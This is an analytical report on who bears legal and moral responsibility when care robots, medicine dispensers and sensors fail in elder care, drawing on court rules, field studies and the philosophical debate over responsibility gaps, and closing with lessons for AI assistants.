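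She could also claim against the manufacturer or the seller under article 9. To prove that the robot braked too late, she would ask the court to obtain the logs under article 17. If the manufacturer refused without good reason, the court could accept that the logs would have counted against it.

The update complicates this claim because China's Product Quality Law exempts a producer if the defect did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The manufacturer could argue that the robot was safe on the day of sale. Her lawyer could reply that the update was a new release, or sue the manufacturer for testing it negligently. It is hard to predict which argument would win.

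Suppose the court finds that the defect and the manager's decision both contributed to the injury. 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) explains how article 1172 of the Civil Code works when a car's defect and a driver's mistake combine. Each party pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if the shares can't be determined. In Mrs Adler's case, a 60:40 split would mean 60,000 from the manufacturer and 40,000 from the home. If the shares were unclear, each would pay 50,000. If the manufacturer had gone bankrupt, she might lose its share unless she could recover it from the seller. A court could also hold the two jointly liable, depending on how it understood the accident.

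#### In the EU

Her lawyer would start by checking when the robot went on the market. If it was in spring 2027, the new directive applies.

The daughter would need enough evidence to make her claim plausible. A carer's statement that the robot used to stop much sooner would help, as would the home's incident report and the date of the update. The court could then order the manufacturer to disclose its logs and test results. If the manufacturer did not comply, the court would presume that the robot was defective.

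She might also argue that hitting a resident is an obvious malfunction, but a robot whose brakes work perfectly can still hit someone who steps out in front of it. Her argument would be much stronger if the robot had kept driving after the impact.

Because the manufacturer controlled the update, it could not avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe when sold. A company that sells a tray-carrying robot to nursing homes can reasonably foresee that they will use it at mealtimes, which would weaken any defense based on the warning in its manual.

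If the court found that a defect caused the injury, the manufacturer would owe Mrs Adler the whole 100,000, even though the manager had contributed. The manufacturer could then try to recover part of this from the home under national law. Mrs Adler would be better off than under a 60:40 split, because she would not have to pursue the home herself. The court could still reduce the award if she had been at fault, but walking slowly to supper does not count as fault.

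### When nobody is liable, or nobody goes to court

Suppose instead that there was no faulty update, the home had chosen a quiet route and trained its staff, and Mrs Adler suddenly stepped backwards into the robot. She might get nothing under either set of rules, because the robot was not defective and nobody was careless. She would then bear the loss herself unless insurance covered her.

Companies sometimes pay without waiting for a court ruling. In March 2026, four humanoid robots were performing at a shopping centre in Linyi, eastern China. Staff had put up a cordon and given repeated warnings, but a boy crossed it and a robot's leg hit him during a martial arts routine. The robot could not stop the routine once it had received the command. The rental company paid all his medical and nutrition costs. One rental operator told Legal Daily that firms often accept full responsibility to avoid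 disputes and keep their customers.

That is generous to the victim, but it depends on the company's goodwill and on whether it can afford the bill. In December 2025, a red carpet caused a robot to topple onto a drinks machine outside a restaurant in Hangzhou. The rental company and the organiser blamed each other. Their contract did not cover the situation, so each bore its own loss. A nursing home could avoid this by agreeing in advance with the robot's provider who checks the floor, who keeps the logs and for how long, and who pays an injured resident while the two parties are in dispute.

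Insurance for such accidents is at an early stage in China. In April 2026 the insurer PICC paid 5,976.87 yuan after a rented robot fell over, which Legal Daily calls the country's first payout on a policy for robots of this kind. Most of the rental firms the newspaper spoke to did not know how to get insurance.

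## Who held responsibility across the cases

None of the court rulings described so far concerns a care robot that injured an older person, so the evidence on responsibility for these devices comes mostly from how people worked with them. The table compares five groups of devices. "Not reported" means that the studies, local routines and news reports on that group do not provide an answer.

| Device | Who chose it | Who kept it working | Who answered its alerts | Who had to explain failures | Who could stop using it |
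|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing-home robots (Hug, Paro, Pepper, Temi, Double) | The home, usually with a manufacturer or research team | Care staff, in Barcelona mostly one caregiver | Not reported | Not reported | The director at Sakura, after staff had rejected or sidelined the robots |
| Medicine dispensers (Nordic countries) | The municipality or regional service, with a nurse selecting clients | Home care staff, with the manufacturer's support line | Home care staff on duty, in some places also relatives | The manufacturer for the 2019 software fault, otherwise not reported | The client's nurse, or a client who unplugged it |
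| Talking dolls (South Korea) | Local governments, sometimes users or families | Care workers in one Seoul district, otherwise not reported | A relative, an official, a care team or the company | Not reported | Users, many of whom lost interest within weeks |
| Night sensors (Norway and Japan) | Norwegian municipalities, Japanese homes | Local project managers and specially trained staff in Norway | Night carers | Not reported for sensor faults, though Japanese homes had to explain falls in court | Not reported |
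| Home robots (MORPHIA, Robbie, ElliQ) | Research teams, a wife in New Hampshire, a state agency in New York | A university team for Robbie, with case managers helping to install ElliQ | A neighbour and a daughter in the one reported fall | Not reported | Not reported |

The table's biggest gap is in the column on explaining failures. Evondos's 2019 notice is the only clear example of anyone explaining a device fault, and the company addressed it to its customers rather than to the people whose missed doses might have gone unnoticed. Nurses and managers must have explained broken robots to residents and families many times, but researchers rarely recorded those explanations.

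### Whether authority moved with the work

The people who kept a device working had rarely chosen it. Brenda Marquis is a partial exception because she asked for a robot herself, but she depends on a university to maintain it.

Staff also had little authority to change how a device behaved. Even the manager at Sakura could not choose Pepper's songs. The best example in these cases of giving authority to the people who do the work is the Norwegian homes' decision to let night carers choose the alarm settings.

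Staff sometimes had more power to stop using a device than to change it. Carers at Sakura could refuse to use Hug because they could still lift residents by hand. A home care worker cannot refuse a dispenser so easily once the service has taken the evening visit off the rota, and a night carer cannot ignore the sensors once the home has ended its rounds. Staff probably lose the power to refuse as a service reorganises around a device, so a manager who wants their honest opinion should ask for it during the trial.

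In private homes, relatives often took on both the work and the authority, including some authority over the older person. Relatives who receive alerts from a medicine dispenser have a task but less control, because home care staff set the dosing times.

### Whether anyone named a team beforehand

Nordic home care services assigned duties most fully, as in Växjö's alert routine. The speaker programme in Pyeongchang also named its responders in advance. Japan's rule on night staffing requires similar planning. The Norwegian homes, however, worked out many of their arrangements after the faults began. Arrangements were looser for Temi, the talking dolls, Robbie and ElliQ.

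This difference probably stems largely from what each device replaced. A dispenser takes over a visit that was already on somebody's rota, so the service has a person to reassign. A doll that keeps someone company replaces no particular visit, so answering it does not automatically become anyone's job. National systems could also explain the difference, since the dispensers were all Nordic and the dolls all South Korean, although the health centre in Pyeongchang, also in South Korea, did assign the work.

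### What reviews of many studies add

Sakura and Barcelona could be unusual homes, so it helps to look at more studies. *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Tunis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 69 studies from 17 countries, including any residential setting that provides long-term care to older people. In 27 of the studies (39%), researchers, nursing staff or relatives helped to run the sessions with the robot.

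This suggests that hidden work is common, but it does not show how often staff did it, because the figure also includes work by researchers and relatives. The other 42 studies may have involved similar help without reporting it. The review also excluded lifting devices, sensors and private homes, and 60 of its 69 studies were about social robots.

It is unclear how much difference the helpers made. Of the few studies that compared sessions with more and less staff involvement, three found better results with more and two with less. One robot that helped with medicines needed a carer present because it could not offer a glass of water, but another that played games with residents freed carers for other tasks. Only one study measured job satisfaction before and after a robot arrived, and it rose significantly only in the comparison group, which had no robot.

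Residents can end up with some of the responsibility too. In two of the studies, older people felt that the robot depended on them, and they did not want that responsibility. A robot designed to seem needy may hold a resident's attention, but it can also give a frail person another worry.

Wong, Hung and colleagues (2024), in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Robots in Long-Term Care Homes*, reviewed 33 publications on what discourages staff from using robots. Staff objected to cleaning and charging the machines, dealing with glitches and teaching residents to use them. In one study, staff hesitated to use a humanoid robot because they feared making mistakes. Training might have helped, but staff in another study worried they had no time for it. Some staff also felt that robots were monitoring their work.

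Staff also disagree about who should be in charge of a robot. *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies that asked nursing staff what they wanted from a robot before it was developed. In two studies, staff thought they should have ultimate control, mainly to keep residents safe. In three others, staff were concerned about protecting residents' autonomy and dignity. Six studies mentioned an emergency off button, which would let a resident or carer stop the robot at once. The home would still have to decide who may switch it back on.

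In another of the 15 studies, a staff member said that expensive robots led to extreme precautions. Homes often locked the robots away when relatives and staff were unavailable, which was when residents needed them most. The people looking after the robots were doing their job, but in doing so they kept them from the residents they were meant for.

### What people expect when a robot fails

These reviews mostly cover workload and control. A few smaller studies come closer to addressing whom people expect to take responsibility for a mistake.

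In 2021, Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues held three online focus groups with 16 German nurses (*Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, 2022). The nurses discussed a robot for holding and repositioning bedridden patients, which was still in development. None of them had used it. One nurse expected that if something went wrong because the robot was "not controlled properly", "the nurse is responsible".

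That remark is about a badly controlled robot, so it does not mean that the nurse expected to be liable for every error. But another nurse in the same group said that nobody could control a voice-controlled robot acting by itself unless they were standing right next to it. If both were right, a moral crumple zone could arise, in which a nurse is liable for failing to control a machine that he or she had no practical way of controlling.

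But when the moderators asked the nurses to name their most urgent concerns, up to three, safety received ten mentions, the effort of using the robot eight, and liability none. Some nurses did worry that employers might use the robot's recordings to hold them accountable. Nielsen and colleagues also interviewed eight patients and relatives, six of whom raised the effect on staffing. Participants feared that the robot might count as a member of staff, which is plausible because Japan lets homes with sensors employ fewer people at night.

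A larger study found that people can approve of a robot without knowing who would be responsible for it. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 298 people in the United States, Mexico and Chile who reported professional experience in healthcare or a connection to it. Participants watched videos of robots that delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs or supported walking. Average overall ratings ranged from 5.46 to 6.59 on a seven-point scale. US participants gave the lowest average rating, to the robot that helped patients into bed.

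In their written answers, some participants asked who would be responsible if a robot malfunctioned while moving a patient. One listed the nurse, the hospital and the manufacturer, and another added the managing therapist and the robot's programmer. Participants also wanted hospitals to settle accountability before using the robots, and to track deliveries so that they could assign responsibility for a wrong medicine. One participant expected to have to watch the bed robot throughout the transfer, which would leave less time for other work. Londoño and colleagues do not report how many people would hold each party responsible, so the answers suggest that people find the question unresolved but are weaker evidence of whom they would blame.

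In *Ethics and Accountability of Care Robots*, Rajamäki and Helin report more confident answers from Finland. In early 2022 they interviewed a lawyer, a practical nurse, the head of a robotics company, an older person's relative and an IT consultant. They conclude that a care provider remains responsible for the quality of its service whether or not it uses robots, and that a human must always be ultimately accountable for what a robot does.

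The second principle is not much use until someone specifies which human is responsible, because it could mean the night carer or the managing director. The relative suggested, more practically, that the provider should know how accountability is divided among its employees and tell patients and relatives.

The head of the robotics company argued that robots should make only yes-or-no decisions. On this view, a wrong decision would come from the robot misreading its surroundings. But someone still has to set the threshold at which the robot treats a reading as an emergency, and the company head called this the real ethical question. A missed emergency can therefore result from a person's choice of threshold as well as from a poor sensor. Rajamäki and Helin go too far when they conclude from five interviews that academic worries about robots and accountability are not relevant to practical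 care.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and an automated system had killed a pedestrian. Participants put more blame on whichever one had made an error, whether human or machine, but when both had made errors, they blamed the machine less.

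If people judge care the way they judge driving, a carer may get more than a fair share of the blame when a sensor sends its alert late and the carer also responds late. But a driver has only one car to watch, while a carer may be late because another resident needed help, and people who know this may be more forgiving.

#### How the expectations compare with practice

Staff were right to expect extra work, at least in the first months. Their fear of losing their jobs has less support, since Japanese homes with robots had more care workers in 2017, although many of the extra workers were part-time.

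The German nurse's expectation about liability is harder to check. A Tokyo court did hold a carer jointly liable for a fall from a lift, so the fear has some basis, but no court in the cases so far held a carer liable for a robot's error. Carers may still get blamed for robots more often than the published evidence suggests, because blame at work often takes the form of a reprimand or a bad reference, which would not appear in court records.

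### Fallback steps and records

Better planning could prevent some disputes about blame. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier deployments of robots and sensors to recommend that every interaction with a robot include a series of fallback steps. If the robot does not understand what someone said, it should try again or show the question on a screen, and then hand over to a person. If it loses its network connection, it should keep its basic functions running and make clear which services are unavailable.

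They also recommend that a robot ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, such as calling an ambulance. This would reduce false alarms, but someone who has collapsed may be unable to respond. The robot should therefore treat silence after a suspected fall as a reason to get help.

The last fallback step works only if the alert reaches a particular person and that person is free to respond. Evondos's 2019 software fault could prevent the alert from reaching them. A home could test its arrangements by triggering an alert at three in the morning, having the first contact ignore it, and timing how long someone takes to arrive.

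Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend several kinds of record:

- For each alert, the system should record the time, how serious the event is, a short reason for the alert, and who saw it and when.
- The care provider should keep track of near misses, false alarms per day and how long the device takes to recover from a fault.
- A risk register should show who is responsible for dealing with each risk and what has changed.
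- The system should give residents, relatives and staff separate permissions, and log when someone turns a personalised setting on or off.

In an invented case, a resident falls on a Thursday night after a bed sensor sends its alert 40 seconds late. The log shows that a carer opened the alert a minute after it arrived, and that a manager had lengthened the sensor's delay on Monday to reduce false alarms. Because the log includes Monday's change, the manager has to explain the delay. Otherwise, investigators might look only at what the carer did in that minute.

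The German nurses' worry about recordings applies to these logs too, because an employer could use them to rank carers by how fast they respond. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues suggest limiting how long the system keeps data and letting people see only what their role requires. A home could also agree with its staff that managers will use the logs to investigate incidents but not to assess individual performance. Staff who trust this agreement will have less reason to work around the system.

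These recommendations are sensible, but Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did not test whether homes that follow them have fewer accidents or fairer investigations. They also note that trials in private homes have no standard way of reporting maintenance time, remote support or types of failure. Without a standard, it will be difficult to compare how much work different robots create.

### What the studies are likely to miss

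Few of the studies were designed to examine responsibility. Of the 69 studies in Trainum and colleagues' 2023 review, 48 collected data only from the people receiving care. Fifteen collected data on staff, and three on relatives or visitors. Researchers who interview only residents will learn whether they liked the robot, but probably not who did the extra work of repairing it.

*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) found 248 publications on the subject and identified at least 60 broad ethical aspects, but the literature lacks observations of what people do after a robot fails.

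Most trials are also too short and too small to detect serious harm. Of the 57 studies in the 2023 review that gave their duration, 37 lasted six months or less, including ten that lasted less than a week. If a type of robot causes one serious injury for every 100 years of use, a six-month trial with ten robots, or five years of use in total, would have only about a one in 20 chance of recording such an injury. A service with 1,000 of these robots would have an average of ten a year. The absence of serious injuries in small trials is therefore weak evidence that the robots are safe, and it means researchers have had few chances to see who takes the blame for one.

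Failed pilots may never be published, because manufacturers have little reason to publicise them and a care home that has stopped using its robot is unlikely to write a paper about it. Wong and colleagues cite research suggesting that organisations have abandoned about 40% of technologies such as home health care robots and information systems over the past two decades. That figure is not specific to care robots, but abandonment appears to be common. All the studies in the 2023 review also used convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to recruit, and people who dislike robots may be less likely to volunteer.

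These gaps probably make harm and blame look rarer than they are. Their effect on estimates of hidden work is less clear. Researchers' help hides some of the work, which lowers the estimates, but short trials capture mainly the difficult first months, which raises them. Repair tickets, incident reports and staff rotas from homes that have used a robot for several years would help show which effect is larger.

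## Whether the cases show a real responsibility gap

Researchers rarely recorded who explained a robot's failure or who took the blame for it, but this doesn't mean nobody was responsible. Few of the failures in elder care are responsibility gaps in Matthias's sense. Most of the devices followed fixed rules, and somebody could usually have prevented the failure, though often nobody had given that person the job.

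### The argument in six steps

Matthias's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew enough to foresee the result.
2. Some machines keep learning while in use and so change the rules they act on.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator of such a machine can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
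4. Often nobody can supervise the machine closely enough to make up for this, because supervision is impossible in principle or costs too much.
5. Society will go on using these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. There is therefore a growing number of machine actions for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Premise 1 is close to the conditions that Porter and colleagues set for moral responsibility, and it is reasonable to grant it for now.

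Premise 2, that the machine learns in use, fits almost none of the care devices. One of Matthias's examples is a set of office lifts that adapt to the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. A system that learns this way has to make some mistakes, so the maker could not have removed them all in advance.

By contrast, Hug moved when a carer pressed a button. Dispensers released medicine at times that staff had set, Pepper ran a ready-made exercise programme, and Robbie gave prompts from a list on the Marquis couple's wall. Some of the software, such as the radar sensor's, may have been developed with machine learning, but the maker can test the trained software if training ends before the sale.

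Temi and the talking dolls come closer to a real responsibility gap. Temi found its own way across the dining hall and interpreted what residents said to it. But when it "went mad" and followed someone around, the cause may have been a fault or a built-in function that someone had triggered by accident. The Hyodol doll now uses ChatGPT, so nobody writes all its replies in advance. Its maker also keeps voice recordings to train the chatbot. If that training happens between versions, the company can test each version before releasing it.

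#### What people could foresee

A machine can be unpredictable without learning in use, so the dolls are still a good test of premise 3. Suppose Mrs Han tells her doll she feels dizzy, and it advises her to skip her blood pressure tablet. Nobody at the company could have predicted that sentence, but anyone who puts a chatbot in the home of a person who takes medicines can foresee that it may give bad advice about those medicines. The company therefore has a duty to test for such advice and block it, and the municipality should ask whether it has.

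Matthias anticipates part of this objection. He argues that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, does not guarantee against errors and so does not help settle who is responsible. He is right that a failure rate does not show who caused a particular failure. But people can be responsible for exposing someone to a known risk even if they could not say when the harm would happen. In the Finnish nursing-home pilot, the dispensing robot failed to deliver about one dose in 50. A manager who knows this and leaves nobody free to respond has chosen to risk residents' health.

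In a footnote, Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate issue. In elder care it is probably the main one, because the provider knows how frail its residents are and can decide which of them should live with the device.

#### Whether anyone could have supervised the machine

Premise 4 has more support. Matthias describes software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check every diagnosis would defeat its purpose. Dispensing robots are similar, since a service saves nothing if a carer has to stand beside each one.

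But he weakens his conclusion by counting supervision as impossible if it is too expensive. If supervision costs too much, someone has decided not to pay for it. A carer alone at night may have no control over how many alerts arrive at once, but the ministry that lowered the staffing minimum and the manager who wrote the rota have some.

Premise 5 affects whether anyone can be blamed for using the machine at all, though it is not needed to show that a gap exists. Sakura could manage without its robots. The premise is stronger for home care services that cannot find enough staff, because the alternative to a dispenser may be a late visit.

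#### Control that nobody was told to use

Someone controlled nearly every part that failed. Evondos wrote the software that stopped at the first phone. In Norway, the IT departments could have moved their night-time updates, but protecting residents at night was apparently not part of their job. The day nurses were responsible for choosing the alarm settings but didn't have the knowledge the task required.

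These are examples of what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call an active responsibility gap. If that counts as a real gap, the cases contain many. But it differs from the gap Matthias describes, because a manager can close it by giving the task to someone with the knowledge, time and authority to do it.

### The careful programmer, the unlucky nurse and the robot's mistake

Mario Kropf, an ethicist at the University of Graz, argues in *Rethinking Backward-Looking Moral Responsibility as Care Robots Move Toward Superintelligence* (Discover Artificial Intelligence, 2026) that current care robots already contribute to gaps in moral responsibility for past bad outcomes. His hypothetical scenarios include a careful programmer, an unlucky nurse and a robot's mistake. He concludes that the robots lack the control, knowledge and intention that moral responsibility requires, but that holding the people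 involved responsible burdens them.

In *Cared for But Not Cared About?*, Kimani (2026) describes a nurse who writes down a concern by hand but does not update the robot's electronic record, and the robot gives a patient fatal medication. Kimani points out that the nurse's duty to the patient has expanded to include keeping the robot's record up to date. She asks whether blaming the nurse gives enough weight to how the system is designed and the workplace organised.

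Kropf's scenario does not depend on the robot having learned anything. The nurse made a mistake, but someone also set up a ward where staff could record a concern in a place the robot did not check. A similar problem can arise in Päijät-Häme, where an old dose may stay in the dispenser after a prescription changes, though staff there can at least treat the change as urgent. If the nurse had no training on which record the robot used, most of the blame should move to whoever introduced the robot. The nurse would then be in a moral crumple zone, but there would be no responsibility gap.

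Responsibility is harder to assign when the programmer has been careful. In an invented case, a programmer tests a delivery robot for a year around walking frames, sticks and wheelchairs. A resident then hangs a dark coat over her frame, the robot fails to detect it, and she falls. If the testing was as thorough as anyone could reasonably expect, blaming the programmer would be unfair. Sometimes nobody deserves blame, as Matthias himself accepted in the case of a technician who loses a vehicle on Mars. The robot's manufacturer may still be liable.

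People might naturally call the same collision the robot's mistake, but that gives the resident nobody to blame. In a later article, *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf (2026) argues that people can properly demand an explanation from a robot, even though they cannot hold it morally responsible as they would a person. He calls this "answerability", which is close to what accountability means here.

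In one of Kropf's examples, a Pepper robot bumps into a nurse, who bumps into a patient, and she spills hot coffee and is hurt. The patient can reasonably ask the nurse for an explanation even though he did not mean to touch her, and his answer may persuade her not to blame him. In another example, a robot called NAO tells a group of residents something private about one of them and then apologises. Kropf accepts that current robots cannot be sincere as a person can. The resident would also want to know who gave the robot his private information and whether it will happen again. The home should answer those questions even if the robot apologises.

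#### A robot that could take the blame

Kropf also argues that super-intelligent care robots could fill responsibility gaps and help prevent bad outcomes. He concludes that assigning moral responsibility in connection with such robots is possible and may even become necessary.

If today's robots escape moral responsibility because they lack control, knowledge and intention, it would seem arbitrary to exempt a future robot that had more of all three than any nurse. Such a robot might also notice a handwritten warning about a medicine and refuse to give it. As robots become more capable, staff may understand less of what the robots do, which would make it harder to hold staff responsible.

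But a robot can prevent a death without being morally responsible for anything. Intelligence alone would not fill the responsibility gap, because people also expect a responsible party to feel remorse, make amends or accept a penalty. Kropf notes in his other article that current robots cannot feel remorse or meaningfully accept sanctions. Greater intelligence might not change that. A care home would also have an interest in blaming the robot. Even if a future robot could deserve some blame, the home and the manufacturer should still have to explain why they put it in charge of someone's medicine.

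### Replies to Matthias

In the overview *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman distinguishes writers who doubt that technology creates responsibility gaps from those who accept the gaps but are not very concerned and those who think people should worry about them.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard doubts that the gap exists because he sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. The Evondos fault supports his view. The company answered for it, as we would expect of a manufacturer without any new theory of responsibility.

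But a flexible process can also settle on the wrong person. After the accident at Three Mile Island, people readily held the operators responsible. People can always find someone to hold responsible, but that person may not deserve it, and Matthias's main concern was fairness.

#### Whether the trouble lies in how people think about responsibility

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace this kind of disagreement to an older dispute. On one view, people are responsible for an outcome if they meet certain conditions, such as having control over it, whatever anyone else thinks. The other view, which goes back to a 1962 paper by the philosopher Peter Strawson, holds that responsibility depends on the practice of holding people responsible, through reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Supporters of this view usually add that the reactions must be fitting, so that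 popular opinion alone doesn't decide who is responsible.

Oimann and Tollon found no author who took the second view and also believed in responsibility gaps. They conclude that the problem comes from how people think about responsibility rather than from advanced technology, though they take no position on whether gaps exist. If they are right, Matthias reaches his conclusion partly because he starts from premise 1, which makes control a condition of responsibility.

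This helps to explain why philosophers have made little progress on the question, but it matters less for most failures in care. Suppose a manager lengthens a sensor's delay without asking the night staff, and a resident falls. The manager had control, and the resident has good reason to resent the manager, so both views hold the manager responsible, and choosing between them would not make the sensor safer. The views differ when nobody had enough control but people still feel that someone should answer for the failure.

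#### Why a gap would matter

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who worry about such gaps to explain more clearly when they occur and why they would be a problem. Suppose that robot dispensers miss one dose in 100 and rushed carers miss five. Clients would be safer with the robots, even if nobody were to blame for the doses the robots missed. Most clients would probably prefer this to having someone to blame, and an insurer could still compensate them.

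This is a strong argument against worrying about blame alone. But people also ask who was responsible so they can find out what went wrong. A service that stops asking might not notice if its robots began to miss three doses in 100. Königs's argument is therefore most convincing where someone still has to investigate failures and compensate the people they harm.

#### From responsibility to control

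Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that the more important problem is a control gap, where an autonomous machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable because control over its behaviour is not good enough. When such a machine causes harm, they argue, either no one is to blame or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame.

This argument suits the care cases well. If a sensor sends its alert too late for one in 20 residents who get up, the home has a problem even if nobody has fallen yet. The argument also focuses on what the home can change before an accident. But even if designers or regulators are indirectly to blame, someone still has to decide how to divide the blame among them and how much risk is acceptable.

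In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) later proposed replacing "responsibility gap" with two more precise concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". If a control misalignment means the wrong people have control, the Norwegian alarm settings are a good example.

#### Gaps that people might welcome

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are good. People sometimes face choices in which every option means failing someone, and they may have to live with the guilt. Leaving the choice to a machine can spare them that guilt, but only if they accept that nobody may be fully responsible for the result.

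A night carer who gets alerts from two rooms at once faces such a choice. If software sent her to room 4, she might feel less guilty about a resident lying on the floor in room 9. This would be a real benefit, especially for someone who has to make this choice several times a week.

However, someone has to decide how the software ranks the alerts, and the carer may face the choice only because the home has too few staff. A responsibility gap that protects her from guilt could also protect the manager who left her alone from blame. Danaher's argument is stronger if the home has enough carers on duty and several residents happen to need help at the same time.

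#### Taking responsibility voluntarily

*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people could close a responsibility gap by declaring that they take responsibility for harm that AI causes. The company that rented out the robots in Linyi did something similar when it paid the injured boy's costs.

A nursing home could promise in writing that its director will explain any accident involving a robot. Residents and relatives would then know whom to ask, though the director would not be to blame for something nobody could have prevented. The home should not have the night carer make this promise, because she would be accepting responsibility without the authority to change the robot or the rota.

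### Three problems that resemble a gap

A failure can look like a responsibility gap when many people contributed to it, but those people still share responsibility. In Norway, cleaners, day staff, IT departments and suppliers all affected whether an alert reached a carer. In *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, Kimani (2026) warns that responsibility spread across a whole network "becomes nobody's specific moral concern". An investigator can still divide the responsibility by asking what each party could have done, as the Chaozhou court did when it ordered the restaurant to bear half the loss.

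Missing records cause a different problem, because someone may be responsible without anyone being able to prove it. If a complete log would reveal a person who should have acted differently, there was no true gap. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) have developed a device that records all interactions with the care robot GARMI so that they can establish what happened in an accident, according to TUM's *Robotics in nursing care*. Such a recorder would still miss decisions made elsewhere, such as a manager's decision to leave only one carer on duty.

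Blaming the carer who was nearest makes it seem that there is no responsibility gap. The mistake may become clear only when someone asks whether the carer could have prevented the harm. If not, the investigation should move on to the people who chose the device, its settings and the staffing.

The table shows which of these problems each case resembles most. Some entries describe a risk, because nobody reported a serious injury or an accusation.

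| Case | Closest match | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hug, Paro and Pepper at Sakura | None of the three | The main problem was extra work that nobody had planned for |
| Temi in Barcelona | Missing records, and a risk of blaming the nearest person | The cause of its strange behaviour is unclear, and one caregiver did most of the work of running it |
| Dispenser fault in 2019 | Missing records | Evondos accepted that its software was at fault but did not say how many alerts had gone undelivered |
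| Talking dolls in South Korea | Too many contributors | Relatives, officials, care teams or the company may receive an alert |
| Night sensors in Norway | Too many contributors | Several departments and suppliers could stop an alert from arriving |
| Reduced night staffing in Japan | A risk of blaming the nearest person | A lone carer may have to answer several alerts at once |
| Robbie in New Hampshire | A risk of blaming the nearest person | Brenda Marquis would be easy to blame if her husband came to harm while she was out |
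| Delivery robot in Chaozhou | None of the three | The court found fault on both sides and divided the loss |

The accounts of MORPHIA, ElliQ and Double do not describe a harmful failure that would test the question.

None of these cases clearly shows the kind of gap Matthias describes. They cannot rule one out either, because few of the devices learned during use and most of the trials were too small to detect rare injuries. The closest example is still the hypothetical robot that learns to save battery power by driving close to the wall, where residents leave their walking frames.

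Suppose the robot's manufacturer had tested it thoroughly, the home had watched it carefully, and nobody had reason to expect the change in its behaviour. If a resident then fell, a defender of Matthias could argue that this was more than bad luck, because people would have blamed a carer who repeatedly pushed a trolley into residents' walking frames. Replacing the carer with a robot leaves the behaviour in place but removes the person who could deserve blame for it.

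That is the best argument that a real gap could arise in care. The resident would have nobody to blame, but the home could still explain what happened and the manufacturer might still have to pay. Once the home knew what the robot had learned, it would also have a duty to stop the robot from driving there, so the home could be blamed if the robot hit another walking frame the next day.

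## What the cases imply for autonomous AI assistants

An AI assistant is software that carries out tasks for a person over several steps without asking for approval of each one. It might book a taxi, answer a letter from the council or reorder medication. Unlike most care robots, an assistant works out its own steps, so the kind of responsibility gap Matthias describes is more likely. But an assistant can also fail in the ordinary ways care robots did, such as when an alert reaches nobody.

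### Robots that run on the same models

Some care robots already use the same kind of AI as AI assistants. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews robots and talking devices built on foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. In most of these robots, the model handles conversation and reasoning while conventional software controls movement. The robots can therefore talk quite freely but do little on their own. The Hyodol doll fits this description.

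One system in the review is close to an AI assistant. It asks older people about their symptoms and writes summaries for clinicians. It has no moving parts, but a mistake in a summary could change what a doctor does.

Qiu and colleagues also found in their review that few studies report how often a system failed or nearly failed, how often it passed a problem to a person, or when a carer should step in. One exception is a study of a humanoid robot that held reflective conversations with older adults. The robot gave a fallback reply to 47% of the requests in its log because it could not identify what the person meant with enough confidence. Asking the person to repeat a request is harmless, but if an assistant messaged his daughter each time instead, she would have to handle nearly half of his requests.

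Some of the systems relied on a hidden human operator for functions that were supposed to be autonomous. Some tests of dementia systems used invented personas or included no people with dementia. Many systems also run on commercial models that can behave differently from one version to the next, so test results may no longer apply after the model changes.

### What carries over

When an assistant is unsure, it can ask someone. Like any alert, that request needs a named recipient who is awake, has time to read it and can act on it. Alarm fatigue is also a risk. A daughter who approves 30 harmless requests a month will probably stop reading them closely, and a request with a wrong dose in it may look like the others.

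Assistants have an advantage over care robots because their questions are often less urgent. Someone climbing out of bed needs the night carer immediately, while an order for tablets can usually wait until morning. A developer can make the assistant hold its less urgent questions until the recipient is free.

AI assistants, like care robots, also depend on supervision that is easy to overlook. In Barcelona, the robot Temi seemed more capable than it was because a caregiver typed some of its dialogue. With an AI assistant, somebody has to correct its mistakes, renew its passwords and tell it when something has changed. This work may be even harder to see than charging a robot, because a relative can do it on a phone during a bus ride.

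Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, is more open about its supervisors. Doctors were still checking every renewal when its chief executive, Matt Pavelle, said that "the AI is still doing all the work", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The doctors' checking was also work, but the company had planned for it, whereas nobody seems to have planned for the caregiver's work in Barcelona.

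The hardest problem may be that many users cannot judge whether the system is right. In a drawing study that Qiu and colleagues cite, older adults preferred approving a robot's suggestions to letting it decide. User approval works for a drawing, because people can see whether they like it, but it works much less well for a medication dose.

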